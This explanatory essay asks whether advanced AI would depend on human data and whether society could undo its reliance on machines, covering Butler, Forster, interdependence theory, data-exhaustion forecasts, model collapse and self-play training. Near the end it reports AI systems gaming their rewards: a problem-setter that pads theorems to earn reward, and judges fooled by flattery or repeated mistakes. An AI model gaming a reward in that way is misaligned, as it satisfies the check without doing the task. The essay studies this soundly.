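# Would advanced AI depend on humans, and can society undo its dependence on machines?

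## What it means for machines and people to depend on each other

Two claims recur in writing about artificial intelligence (AI) and technology more broadly. One is that AI, however capable it becomes, would still need people to supply new information, set its goals or keep it running. The other is that society now relies on machines so heavily that it could no longer give them up.

Either claim can be true without the other. A wind-up clock stops within days if nobody winds it, but its owner loses little when it stops. No example of the opposite case exists yet, but an automated industry that mined its own ore, built its own chips and repaired its own power stations would need no people, and the people it fed might starve if it stopped. The two claims also concern different machines. AI's supposed need for people mostly concerns systems more capable than today's, while society's need for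 machines concerns existing water pumps, power grids and payment systems, which mostly contain no AI. Evidence for one claim is therefore rarely evidence for the other.

### Butler and Forster

Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, made both claims in a June 1863 letter to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. *Darwin Among the Machines*, which he signed "Cellarius", describes machines, half in earnest, as a new kingdom of life descended from the lever. Machines cannot breed, so people build them, fuel them, repair them and turn the dead ones into new machines. Butler concludes that until machines grow reproductive organs they are "entirely dependent upon man for even the continuance of their species". He wavers on how long that will last. He first says that people will "always" do the breeding, but later allows that machines may develop reproductive organs because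 it is in people's interest, and notes that machinery already helps to make machinery.

Butler also predicts that people will become to machines what the horse and the dog are to people, and that machines will probably treat people well because they will need them as people need livestock. To show how strong that need is, he imagines that every animal in Great Britain except man dies and that a catastrophe also cuts the country off from abroad. The argument depends heavily on the second condition, because with its ports open Britain would import meat and new breeding stock, and the loss would be expensive but survivable.

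The letter ends by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine. Butler writes that if someone objects that this is impossible, the objection proves that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest".

Butler says in the preface to his 1872 novel *Erewhon* that he rewrote and enlarged the letter in 1865, and that a second article, which looked at machines from a different angle, also went into the book. The novel's narrator visits a country that has abolished most of its machinery, and he presents "The Book of the Machines", the treatise that persuaded its people to do so. Its author argues that machines are no less a species for needing human help to reproduce, since red clover needs the bumblebee and nobody says that clover has no reproductive system. He also argues that if people lost every tool, including knives and clothes, along with all machine-made food and all knowledge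 of mechanics, humanity would be extinct in six weeks.

That thought experiment doesn't show whether people could recover from losing their machines, because Butler's author assumes they lose the know-how too. His six weeks is how long people would last without equipment or any means of making more. He concludes that total destruction is out of the question, so people should destroy as many machines as they can spare. The Erewhonians destroy everything invented in the previous 271 years and survive without it. A rival writer in the novel objects that machines are extra limbs of the human body. If he is right, there are only people, well or badly equipped, and the question of mutual dependence hardly arises.

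Four decades later, E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909) described how this dependence might deepen. Humanity lives underground, each person alone in a cell to which the Machine delivers air, food, light, music and conversation. The people who designed it are dead, and no one alive "understood the monster as a whole". While the Machine still works, the authorities abolish respirators, the masks that let people visit the surface, and so remove the way out. Repairs fall to a Mending Apparatus that is itself part of the Machine. When the music goes wrong and the bathwater begins to stink, people complain and then get used to it. When the beds fail to appear, they learn that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair. Finally communication, light and air fail, and the inhabitants die. Exiles known as the Homeless are still alive outside, according to the one character who has met them. Dependence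 grows in this story because the alternatives to the Machine, and the people who knew how to use them, disappear, while the Machine itself never improves.

### The cost that remains after adjustment

Butler's six weeks and Forster's last days both show the harm of a sudden stop. Research on international relations offers a better way to measure dependence. In *Power and Interdependence* (2012, first published in 1977), Keohane and Nye distinguish sensitivity from vulnerability. Sensitivity is how quickly and how badly a change abroad hurts a country while its policies stay the same. Vulnerability is the harm the country still suffers after it has changed its policies in response.

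Keohane and Nye's standard case is oil. Two countries each import 35 percent of what they use, so a price rise hurts both about equally at first. If one can switch to domestic sources at moderate cost and the other has none, the second is far more vulnerable. A high import share is therefore not enough to show vulnerability. The United States bought about 85 percent of its bauxite abroad, but Keohane and Nye don't call it vulnerable without knowing how much money and time substitutes would require. Ranking countries by initial harm can even give the opposite order from ranking them by vulnerability. In one of their illustrations, the country that suffers most at first has almost escaped the cost two periods later, while countries that suffered less at first still bear costs.

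Suppose two nurses each drive 25 kilometres to the same hospital, and both lose the use of their cars on the same day. Each spends $80 on taxis that day, so their sensitivity is equal. By the next week, one has found a bus that costs her $30 a month more than driving did. The other's village has no bus, and her cheapest option is a room near the hospital at $500 a month. Their vulnerability differs by a factor of more than sixteen, and nobody could have predicted that from what they spent on the first day.

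Baldwin (1980), in *Interdependence and power*, thought that only one of these quantities should be called dependence. He pointed out that sensitivity doesn't imply anything about how much worse off the parties would be if the relationship ended, whereas people who speak of depending on another country have usually meant that they would be much worse off without it. He found this meaning in a seventeenth-century remark about relying on foreign hemp, and he credited the political scientist Kenneth Waltz with an earlier version of the distinction, from 1970. On Baldwin's usage, which is more helpful here, A depends on B if losing B would leave A much worse off even after A had time to find substitutes.

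In that definition, "cost" has a plain meaning for people, who can go hungry or die. An AI system may have no welfare to lose, so for it the word has to mean a loss of function, where the system stops, gets worse, ceases to improve, or fails at whatever it is pursuing. "Time to find substitutes" also matters, because people have to survive until they find them. If a country could rebuild its food supply by hand in ten years, but its people would starve in ten weeks, it is dependent in the sense that they care about.

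### Useful, necessary, and necessary as they are

People who say that one side needs the other often treat three separate questions as one: whether the other side is useful, whether it is necessary, and whether it is necessary in its present numbers and condition.

It is easy to show that something is useful, but it is necessary only if no substitute exists at a bearable price. Keohane and Nye compare a country that imports all its oil with one that imports furs, jewelry and perfume of the same value. Both gain from the trade, but an interruption would hurt the oil importer far more. Similarly, human writing might continue to improve AI systems a little each year, even if their developers would suffer little from losing it. Much of the disagreement about whether AI needs people comes from treating evidence that people are useful to it as proof that they are necessary.

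Even if machines really need humans, that need doesn't determine how many humans they keep or how they treat them, so Butler's optimism about kind machines fails. A sheep farmer needs sheep, but he doesn't need every sheep, or wild or old ones, and he decides how many live and for how long. Butler saw this problem and answered that machines cannot eat people, but that removes only one of the dangers of being kept for someone else's needs. An AI system that could not run without ten thousand engineers would fully depend on humans, but that need would do nothing to protect the other eight billion people.

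Likewise, society may depend on some machines but not others. A city that cannot survive without pumps and power stations may still manage without many of the devices they supply. The Erewhonians make this distinction when they give up the machines invented in the previous 271 years and keep the rest. The claim that society cannot give up machines is much weaker if it means only that society cannot give up all of them at once.

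### Three obstacles to giving something up

A dependence is reversible if those involved could end it without more hardship or delay than they could bear. Several things can prevent this.

The obstacle to ending a dependence may be technical, because no working alternative exists or nobody remembers how to build one. It may be economic, because an alternative exists but would ruin those who adopted it. Or it may be political, because the alternative is affordable but the people who would have to agree on it do not. Keohane and Nye give an example of each, though they don't use these labels. Japan was exposed to oil prices because of its geology, and could not escape without drastic costs. The Soviet Union of the early 1970s could have stopped buying American grain by slaughtering livestock and eating less meat, which was feasible but very unattractive. The United States after 1973 had more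 options than Japan, but a lack of domestic consensus delayed its new energy policy. These differences also affect bargaining, since the side that can leave more easily has a source of power over the other.

Butler's letter overlooks all this when it takes the objection that destroying the machines is "impossible under the present condition of human affairs" as proof that humanity lacks the power to destroy them. People in 1863 could have broken a steam engine with a hammer. The obstacles were the losses that destroying the machines would cause and the lack of anyone willing to bear them, and either could change in a way that a missing technology could not.

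One kind of obstacle can also turn into another. In Forster's story, the citizens quietly accept a decision to abolish respirators, which they could at first have reversed. Once the masks are gone and the Machine that might have made new ones is failing, the lack of masks becomes a physical barrier.

### How developers build an AI system, and where people come in

How AI learns partly determines whether it depends on people. Most of today's leading systems are large language models, which are networks of adjustable numbers that take in text, and often images, and produce text. Building one takes two main stages, with smaller steps in between.

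In pretraining, the network processes mostly human text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and tries at each point to predict the next token. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly after each error. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the later stages, calls next-token prediction the only skill the model gains from pretraining and the source of all its knowledge. The resulting model continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports training the larger of two models on 33 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives a figure of 45 trillion, including images. Millions of people contribute to pretraining, mainly as authors, and nearly all of them were writing for some other purpose. A much smaller group decides what to collect and what to discard.

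Developers then prepare the network for the second stage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a "mid-training" step on 100 to 500 billion tokens of selected mathematics, science and code. It cites an experiment, OctoThinker, in which the same reinforcement-learning recipe greatly improved the reasoning of Qwen models but failed on Llama models, and it attributes the difference to each family's earlier training data. Two model families are weak evidence for a general rule, but if the explanation is right, the later stage amplifies habits the model already has, such as checking its own work, and can do little where they are missing. Developers also show the model worked examples of good answers, written or selected by people or produced by other models.

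Reinforcement learning, the second main stage, needs no example to copy. The model attempts a task, receives a score, and shifts toward whatever scored well. Human involvement depends on who or what gives the score. In one method, people say which of two answers they prefer, and a second model often learns to imitate their choices and judge in their place. *What Broke & Why* warns that flattery and padding can fool such a judge. In another method, a program checks the result, for instance by running tests on code. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that its developers chose automatic checks because every task in their collection had a clear right answer, so they didn't need a separate judge that might be unreliable.

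A small chess experiment in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) shows both stages. The researchers collected 54 billion tokens of games that people had played on Lichess in 2022 and pretrained their models on portions of them. They then trained the models on supervised examples before giving them puzzles from a set of 156,000. A model received a score of 1 if every move in its answer matched the solution and 0 otherwise. No person judged the attempts, but people had played the games, and the researchers had chosen the puzzles and defined success.

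Even the choice of training tasks is becoming automatic. DeepSeek says it made no substantial changes to the training algorithms for V4.1-Flash and put its effort into the data, building automated pipelines that generate tasks and the simulated environments where the model attempts them. People designed those pipelines but no longer have to write each task.

By Baldwin's standard, training on human writing does not by itself make a model dependent on the people who wrote it. If everyone stopped writing tomorrow, DeepSeek would still have the 33 trillion tokens of text it collected and could train another model on them. Models would continue to depend on people only if they needed new facts, new judgments and new kinds of problem that the existing text does not contain and that nothing else could supply at an acceptable cost. The obvious substitute for new human writing is text written by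 models, and the best-known objection to it is model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy when successive models train on the output of earlier ones.

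## Why models trained on their own output lose information

The argument that AI will always need human writers usually rests on the limited supply of human text and the tendency of models to get worse when trained on other models' output. Mills (2025), an anthropologist at the University of Aberdeen, combines the two in *Replaced by bots?*, published in Times Higher Education. He argues that language models rework what people have written and need a constant supply of new writing to keep their answers current. As people use AI for more of their writing, its output enters later training sets unlabelled, and small errors compound like audio feedback. AI also reduces the pay and recognition that lead people to write. He concludes that AI "cannot replace us because it depends so deeply on what we do", and adds that people are no more its rivals than wheat or dairy livestock are humanity's. Butler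 made much the same comparison, which is not reassuring in either case.

Prospect's *What happens when AI trains itself?* (2023) made this argument before Mills. It compared human writing to the aquifers under the American West, which took thousands of years to fill and which farmers have nearly emptied in places. The comparison misleads in one respect: unlike pumped water, a text is still there after a model has trained on it. Human text "runs out" only in the sense that developers can't find more of it to make the next training set bigger.

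### How much human text there is

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the usable stock of public human text at around 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 to 1,000 trillion. Most of the researchers worked at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI.

Villalobos and colleagues based their estimate of the stock of web text on Google's index, which they took to hold about 250 billion pages. At 7,000 bytes of plain text a page and four bytes a token, that comes to about 440 trillion tokens. When they let each of these numbers vary, the median estimate rose to 510 trillion, with a range from 130 to 2,100 trillion. They then made two corrections that roughly cancel. They judged that only 10 to 40 percent of web text is worth keeping after duplicates are removed, and they multiplied the stock by three to five because developers can train on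 the same text several times.

If training sets kept growing at their past rate, a single training run would use the whole stock in about 2028, and most likely between 2026 and 2032. But many developers train small models on far more text than is efficient, because small models are cheaper to run. At five times the efficient ratio of text to model size, the date moves up to 2027, and at a hundred times, to 2025.

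An earlier version of the forecast, from 2022, projected that high-quality text would run out by 2024. Within two years, two findings about how to use existing text had pushed that date back by four years. Carefully filtered web pages trained models better than collections of books and papers did, which made the usable stock five times larger. Training on the same text repeatedly increased the effective stock by another factor of two to five.

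Most published figures since then fall well short of the forecast for 2026. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that the largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and were growing 2.4-fold a year, which implies nearly 60 trillion in 2026. DeepSeek trained the larger of its V4 models on 33 trillion that year. A table from Epoch AI that runs to August 2025 lists 30 trillion for Meta's Llama 4 and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3. It also lists 150 trillion for one OpenAI model but only 23 trillion for a smaller one released the same day, with no explanation of the difference. Excluding the 150 trillion figure, the largest of these training sets is about 12 percent of the estimated stock, though some leading developers don't publish the size of theirs.

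Elon Musk has said that the shortage of training data has already arrived, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that the world has reached "peak data". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* quotes both and disputes this framing. *Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) states in its first sentence that developers have exhausted high-quality human data, but its introduction cites only projections that they soon will.

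Villalobos and colleagues disagree with Mills's conclusion. They expect developers to get past the shortage by using other kinds of data, by making models learn more from each token, and by training on text that models write. Paying people to write more would hardly help. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, and their wages would come to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's models alone were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in early 2024, which over a year would be about half as many words. Machine-written text is therefore the obvious substitute, if models can learn from it without getting worse.

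### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

Model collapse is easiest to follow in a model with only two numbers, a mean and a variance. Suppose the heights in a population follow a bell curve with variance σ². A researcher measures n people and fits a bell curve to their heights. She then discards the measurements, draws n imaginary heights from the fitted curve, fits a new curve to those, and repeats the process.

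Suppose she fits by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes her sample most probable. The fitted mean is then the sample's average, and the fitted variance is the average squared distance from it. This variance comes out slightly too small. The sample's average is by construction the point from which the squared distances add up to least, so measuring from it gives a smaller total than measuring from the true mean would. On average the shortfall is σ²/n, and the expected fitted variance is

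σ² − σ²/n = (1 − 1/n)σ².

The next generation starts from the fitted curve and loses the same fraction again, so after t generations the expected variance is (1 − 1/n)^t σ².

| Sample size n | Expected variance left after 10 generations | After 100 | After 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

These are averages over many runs of the whole experiment. A typical run loses more variance than the average suggests, because a few runs that keep much more of it pull the average up. With n = 100, the median run has about 13 percent of its variance left after 100 generations.

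The researcher might try the standard correction, dividing by n − 1 instead of n, which keeps the expected variance the same in every generation, but her curves still collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that even with this correction the variance goes to zero with probability 1, while the expected distance between the fitted curve and the original grows without limit. Repeated multiplication by a random factor can shrink a quantity toward zero in nearly every run while its average across runs stays the same. For example, if a number is multiplied each round by either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal chances, its average never changes. Yet one round of each leaves three quarters of the starting number, so nearly every run shrinks toward zero while a few grow large enough to keep the average constant.

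Models trained on their own output lose rare cases first. In the bell curve, losing 63 percent of the variance barely affects heights near the middle, but heights at least three of the original standard deviations from the mean drop from about one in 370 draws to less than one in a million. Separate items, such as words or facts, can disappear completely. If a fact appears in one document in 10,000 and a model writes 10,000 documents for its successor, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them contains the fact. The successor then gives it a probability of zero and never writes it, so no later model can recover it. A fact found in one document in 100 is practically certain to survive the same round. Shumailov and colleagues show that if this continues for long enough, only one item remains, and that each item's chance of being the survivor equals its share of the original data.

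These losses come only from finite samples, and larger samples slow them. Shumailov and colleagues name two other sources of error that more data doesn't remove. One is a model too simple for its subject, such as a single bell curve fitted to a population with two peaks. The other is bias in the training procedure.

### The same loss in a language model

Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They first trained it further on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text, which lowered its perplexity from 115 to 34. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a perplexity of 34 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens.

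They then cut the collection into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model generate the next 64 after each block, producing an artificial collection of the same size. They trained the next model on that collection, then had it generate one for the model after it. They ran each version of the experiment five times.

Later models trained on none of the original text still learned part of the task but performed worse. The article gives the loss as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean that perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points or that it rose from 20 to 28. Mixing a random 10 percent of the original text into each round of training kept the loss minor. The models' output changed more visibly than the scores suggest. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued writing about architecture, with some errors. The fifth-generation model listed languages into which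 something had been translated, and the ninth listed jackrabbits by the colour of their tails.

Later models produced more of the text to which the first model assigned a high probability, but also some that it would almost never have produced, so collapse involves new errors as well as lost variety. Shumailov and colleagues suspected that repetition was the cause and penalised it, but perplexity doubled compared with the original.

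Several design choices make the loss larger than a developer would probably see. The models generated text by beam search, which looks for the most likely continuation and so removes unusual text even before any is lost by chance. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, list methods that favor likely text among the causes of collapse. The model was tiny by current standards, and the harsher version of the experiment kept none of the original data from one generation to the next. The experiment is good evidence that language models can collapse, but it doesn't show much about how fast this would happen with a carefully assembled training set.

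### Replacing real data or adding to it

Developers have no reason to throw away the text they already have. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that error grows without limit if each generation's synthetic data replaces the real data, but that collapse doesn't occur if the synthetic data is added to the real data.

To see why, suppose the researcher in the height example knows the spread of heights and estimates only the mean. Each round of sampling has an error with variance σ²/n. If each batch replaces the last, these errors add up, and their variance after t rounds is tσ²/n. If she keeps every batch, the one from round t makes up 1/t of the pool, so its error moves the mean 1/t as much and adds 1/t² as much variance. Because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, the total variance never exceeds 1.65σ²/n. With n = 100, the variance of the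 error after a hundred rounds equals that of the heights themselves if she replaces each batch, but stays below 1.65 percent of it if she keeps them all.

In a master's thesis, *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) similarly concluded that for bell curves and linear regression, collapse occurs unless the data grows fast enough or stays in the training pool. Even when generated data fully replaces the earlier data, the result may not always be nonsense. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* describes a very simplified network in which generations that learn from generated data can settle on a structured dataset.

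Old web pages mostly stay up when new ones appear, so the web is closer to accumulation than to replacement. Villalobos and colleagues cite estimates that 2 to 16 percent of links stop working each year, but developers who saved copies of the pages still have them.

Synthetic data can make a model worse even when the error stays bounded. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports, from work by Kazdan and colleagues, that accumulating a great deal of synthetic data gives a worse final model than training on real data alone. Dohmatob and colleagues went further and described "strong model collapse", which *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) summarises as collapse that persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed. Xie and Hu's review adds that a small proportion of synthetic data can be enough to cause collapse, and that larger models tend to amplify the problem.

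This result and that of Gerstgrasser and colleagues can both hold, although they seem to contradict each other. Suppose the true mean height is 170 centimetres and a flawed model generates heights that average 172. If one measurement in a hundred comes from the model, the estimated mean settles at 170.02. The error is bounded, as Gerstgrasser and colleagues would expect, but more data in the same mixture won't bring the estimate closer to 170. Whether this counts as "collapse" depends on whether the term means that the error grows without limit or only that more data stops reducing it.

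Schaeffer and colleagues objected in 2025 that researchers use "model collapse" to mean several things. Gerstgrasser and colleagues had already found at least four meanings in the literature: error that grows without limit, output that shrinks to one or a few types, output that spreads until everything is equally likely, and the amplification of flaws from earlier models. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) uses another definition, under which a model has collapsed if its error is much larger than it would be with the same amount of natural data. A model could meet that definition and still be better than its predecessor. Mills's prediction that AI will stall requires collapse in one of the more severe senses, and the evidence for those comes mainly from experiments that discard the original data.

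### How much outside data is enough

Two studies from 2026 tried to find out how much real data prevents collapse. Marchi and colleagues treat a model as a list of probabilities θ, one for each thing it might produce. Each round adds synthetic data and fresh human data to a growing pool, with μ human items for every synthetic one. In the long run the model follows

dθ/dt = τ(θ) − θ + μ(θ₀ − θ) + ε,

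where θ₀ is the human distribution and ε is the training error. The term τ(θ) is what the model actually writes, which depends on a setting called temperature. At temperature 1 it writes in proportion to its probabilities. Below 1 it favours whatever is already likely, so at temperature 0.5 an 80–20 split becomes 94–6.

Temperature limits how much accumulation protects a model. Marchi and colleagues describe an earlier proof that without fresh human data, a model in this setup very probably degenerates even if all earlier data stays in the pool. It ends up either repeating a small set of outputs or treating all outputs as equally likely. A growing pool partly cancels out random errors, but not a distortion that goes in the same direction every round.

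Marchi and colleagues' main theorem gives a value of μ that is enough to keep the model near a stable point. It assumes that the training error stays within a limit, that a stable point exists, that every possible output has some chance of appearing in the human data, and that the human distribution never changes. At temperature 1, the resulting ratio is more than eight human items for every synthetic one for a model with only two equally likely outputs, and more than two million for a model with a thousand. They take this to mean that preventing collapse requires more human data than earlier work implied. But the theorem only shows that such ratios are sufficient, and their size probably reflects the method of proof more than any real need. At temperature 1 the first two terms of the equation cancel, and any steady supply of human data, however small, pulls the model back toward θ₀, though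 a smaller supply leaves a larger remaining error.

Wu and colleagues consider a network of models that train on each other's output, all trained to learn the same thing. Error stays under control if every model in the network learns from a stable source, either directly or through other models. In one example, a model that trains only on its own output collapses. A second model that learns from both the first model and a stable source also collapses, so a connection to good data doesn't protect a model that keeps taking in bad data. They prove the error result for linear regression and, when samples are very large, for a broader class of statistical methods. Neither proof covers the full training of a modern language model.

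Both studies define the outside source more broadly than their references to human and natural data suggest. Marchi and colleagues say in a footnote that "human data" can be any data from a fixed external distribution. Wu and colleagues count even a model that was trained once on real data and never updated again as a stable source. Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept the original dataset in the pool, and like the other two sources, it doesn't require people to keep writing.

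According to *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), each round of training on synthetic data loses information about the real distribution. More training on a model's own output can't restore that information, so the model needs an outside source to correct it. An archive of old human text can provide that correction for everything it contains. Developers would have to keep the archive free of machine-written text, which is easiest with pages saved before language models became common. Shumailov and colleagues think this gives an advantage to companies that collected their data early.

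An archive contains no information about what happened after it was made. The theorems of Marchi and of Wu avoid this problem by assuming that the target never changes. Mills has a stronger case here, because a model needs information from next year to describe next year's world, and that information will be harder to get from people if they write less in public, as he fears. But thermometers and laboratory instruments can also supply facts that nobody has written down, and automatic checks can identify which of a model's own answers are right.

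## How AI systems learn without human examples

A model can get the outside correction it needs from the rules of a board game, which determine who won, or from a computer that runs a program it wrote to see whether the program works. In each case the model makes an attempt, and the check provides new information about whether the attempt succeeded. The methods differ mainly in how much people have to provide before the check can run.

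### Learning Go from its rules

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go without seeing any human games. Earlier versions of AlphaGo started by imitating expert moves, and one of them beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

AlphaGo Zero learns by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. At first both are random. Before each move, the program explores 1,600 continuations, concentrating on moves that have a high probability or have been explored little so far. The moves it explores most are usually better than those the network initially rated most probable. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner, and training shifts the network's probabilities toward the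 moves explored most and its estimates toward the actual result. The improved network then guides a better search.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60 percent and move B 30 percent, but the search finds that A loses a group of stones six moves later, so it mostly explores B. Training then raises the probability of B. The rules already implied that A was bad, but the network's probabilities didn't reflect this until the program had worked through the consequences.

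Even a strong network could learn from the search. After 40 days of training, the network had a rating of 3,055 on the Elo scale when it played on its first guesses alone, and 5,185 when it used the search. A 200-point lead on this scale means winning about three games in four.

After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. A larger version trained for 40 days won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had learned partly from human games and had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network started out stronger and predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught program overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours.

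*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero, a more general version of the method, reached a superhuman level in chess and shogi within 24 hours of starting from random moves. People still supplied the rules, the search procedure, the network design and the computers. The rules were especially valuable because AlphaGo Zero could use them to play about 19 games a second and score every one correctly. Few activities outside games can be simulated as quickly and scored as reliably.

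### Answer keys and proof checkers

AI systems come closest to learning without human examples in mathematics and programming, because a program can score a model's attempts against an answer key or a set of tests. The model usually writes several solutions to each problem, and training makes those that scored above the group's average more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

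DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model to make DeepSeek-R1-Zero. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the rewards came only from fixed rules that checked the answer and its format. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that the model's score on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. The score reached 86.7 percent with majority voting, where the model answers each question many times and submits its most common answer. R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek trained the finished R1 partly on about 800,000 selected samples. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME 2024.

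People wrote the text used for pretraining and compiled the questions and answers. Checking the model's answers gives it very little information, and none if it never finds a correct one. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has less than a 1 percent chance of producing a success to learn from in eight attempts.

For this reason, some researchers think that training with verifiable rewards only brings out abilities that pretraining had already created. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that the effect is concentrated in a few words where the model chooses how to proceed. If researchers replace the original model's choices at those points with the trained model's, they recover most of the gain in accuracy. For the Qwen3 models, starting the answer with a cue such as "Alright" recovers much of the gain. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues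 instead that training on simple subtasks lets a model build complex chains of reasoning that it lacked before. It cites experiments with artificial puzzles in which training greatly increased the share of problems that a model could solve at least once in many attempts.

The practical difference between these views may be small. If a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it solves the problem about once in a thousand attempts. If training raises its success on each step to 95 percent, it solves the problem about 60 percent of the time, even though it could already do each step before the training. But the model can't use this kind of practice to learn facts that nothing in its training material implies, such as the result of last week's election.

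Proof checkers let AI systems practise this way without an answer key. Lean, the best known, is a programming language for mathematics that accepts a proof only if every step follows. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) reports that DeepMind's AlphaProof started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by people and then generated a hundred million more. It had 80 million mathematical statements to work on, which it had automatically translated into Lean (Nature Asia, 2025). Together with a geometry program, it solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, matching the score of a silver medallist.

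### Models that set their own problems

A model that practises on a fixed set of problems eventually solves most of those within its reach. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a model write new problems for itself. Each problem has a short program, an input and an output, with one of the three hidden. The model must predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs. Python, the programming language, runs each proposed program to confirm that it works and gives the same result twice, and later checks the model's answer.

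The same model sets the problems and solves them. Its reward for setting a problem is one minus its success rate at solving it, or zero if it always or never succeeds. If it solves a problem in two attempts out of eight, for example, the reward is 0.75. This pushes the model to set problems that are hard but still possible.

Zhao and colleagues emphasise that one of their models beat rivals trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. The result depends on which model the training starts from. The table compares their models' average scores on coding and mathematics tests with those of the best rival that started from the same model.

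| Starting model | Before training | Problems set by the model | Problems chosen by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 46.8 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 50.4 | 44.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 20.5 |

Training on problems set by the model produced much better results in one case and slightly worse results in the other two. That is still a strong result for a method that used no human-written problems in this stage. However, all three models had already learned from enormous amounts of human text and code, and the weakest model gained the least.

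Later systems struggled to keep improving. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that training often collapses after early gains, partly because the new problems differ in wording but exercise the same reasoning. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) finds that once a model has learned all it can, further training is like the model copying itself. Systems without a program to check answers can also reward mistakes. Agent0, described in *Learning What to Practice* (2026), treats the model's most common answer as correct, so if the model makes the same mistake in six out of ten attempts, Agent0 rewards the mistake.

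Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, traced the stalling in formal mathematics to the problem-setter, which learned to get its reward by producing artificially complicated theorems. In one version of their experiment, over 80 percent of its theorems ended in a string of alternatives joined by "or". They gave the model a third role as a guide, which scores each new theorem for clarity and for relevance to a target theorem the model hasn't yet proved. After 200 rounds, a model with 7 billion adjustable numbers had proved more of the 3,323 targets than a model with 671 billion proved in four attempts at each. The small model had made about 1,600 attempts at each target and trained on its successes, so the result shows how much practice can add, but doesn't show that the small model is better at mathematics.

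Bailey and colleagues' system still depended on people. Its targets were mathematics problems written by people and translated into Lean by software, and the researchers read the model's theorems during a long test run and revised the guide's instructions whenever they spotted a new flaw. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, prove that under certain assumptions about how theorems connect, a system of this kind can keep growing its stock of proved theorems exponentially. Their framework also corrects for the tendency to produce unimportant theorems, because a proof checker doesn't assess whether a theorem is worth proving.

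Anyone can easily check a machine's proof by running it through Lean, without trusting the model or its developer. But Lean can't confirm that a formal statement means what a mathematician intended, and translation errors made some candidate problems in the Stanford experiment impossible to prove. Claims about a prover's ability are also harder to confirm than its proofs. Bailey and colleagues estimate that their method would eventually solve 7 percent more problems than ordinary reinforcement learning, but they base this on a curve fitted to their own training run.

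*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that trained on real programs by alternating between two roles. In one, it broke a program, for example by deleting code or undoing past changes, and wrote tests that exposed the fault. In the other, it repaired the damage. Its scores on two benchmarks rose by 10.4 and 7.8 points, more than they did with the same training on fault descriptions and tests that people had written or selected.

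People wrote the programs, however, and Wei and colleagues think this was necessary. They argue that a model in a closed system like Absolute Zero can't learn anything beyond its existing knowledge and the rules of its environment. A person alone with a Python interpreter could learn every detail of Python, but not what programmers have put into real software.

### Rewards from the world

Silver and Sutton want AI systems to learn from the consequences of their actions, with rewards based on measurements taken afterwards. Usually an expert judges an answer before anyone has acted on it, so a system can't discover a strategy that the expert undervalues. Under their proposal, a health assistant could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, and a system for designing materials could learn from the strength of the materials made from its designs. People can also report outcomes, such as how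 a cake tasted, which is better evidence about the recipe than the judgment of an expert who has only read it.

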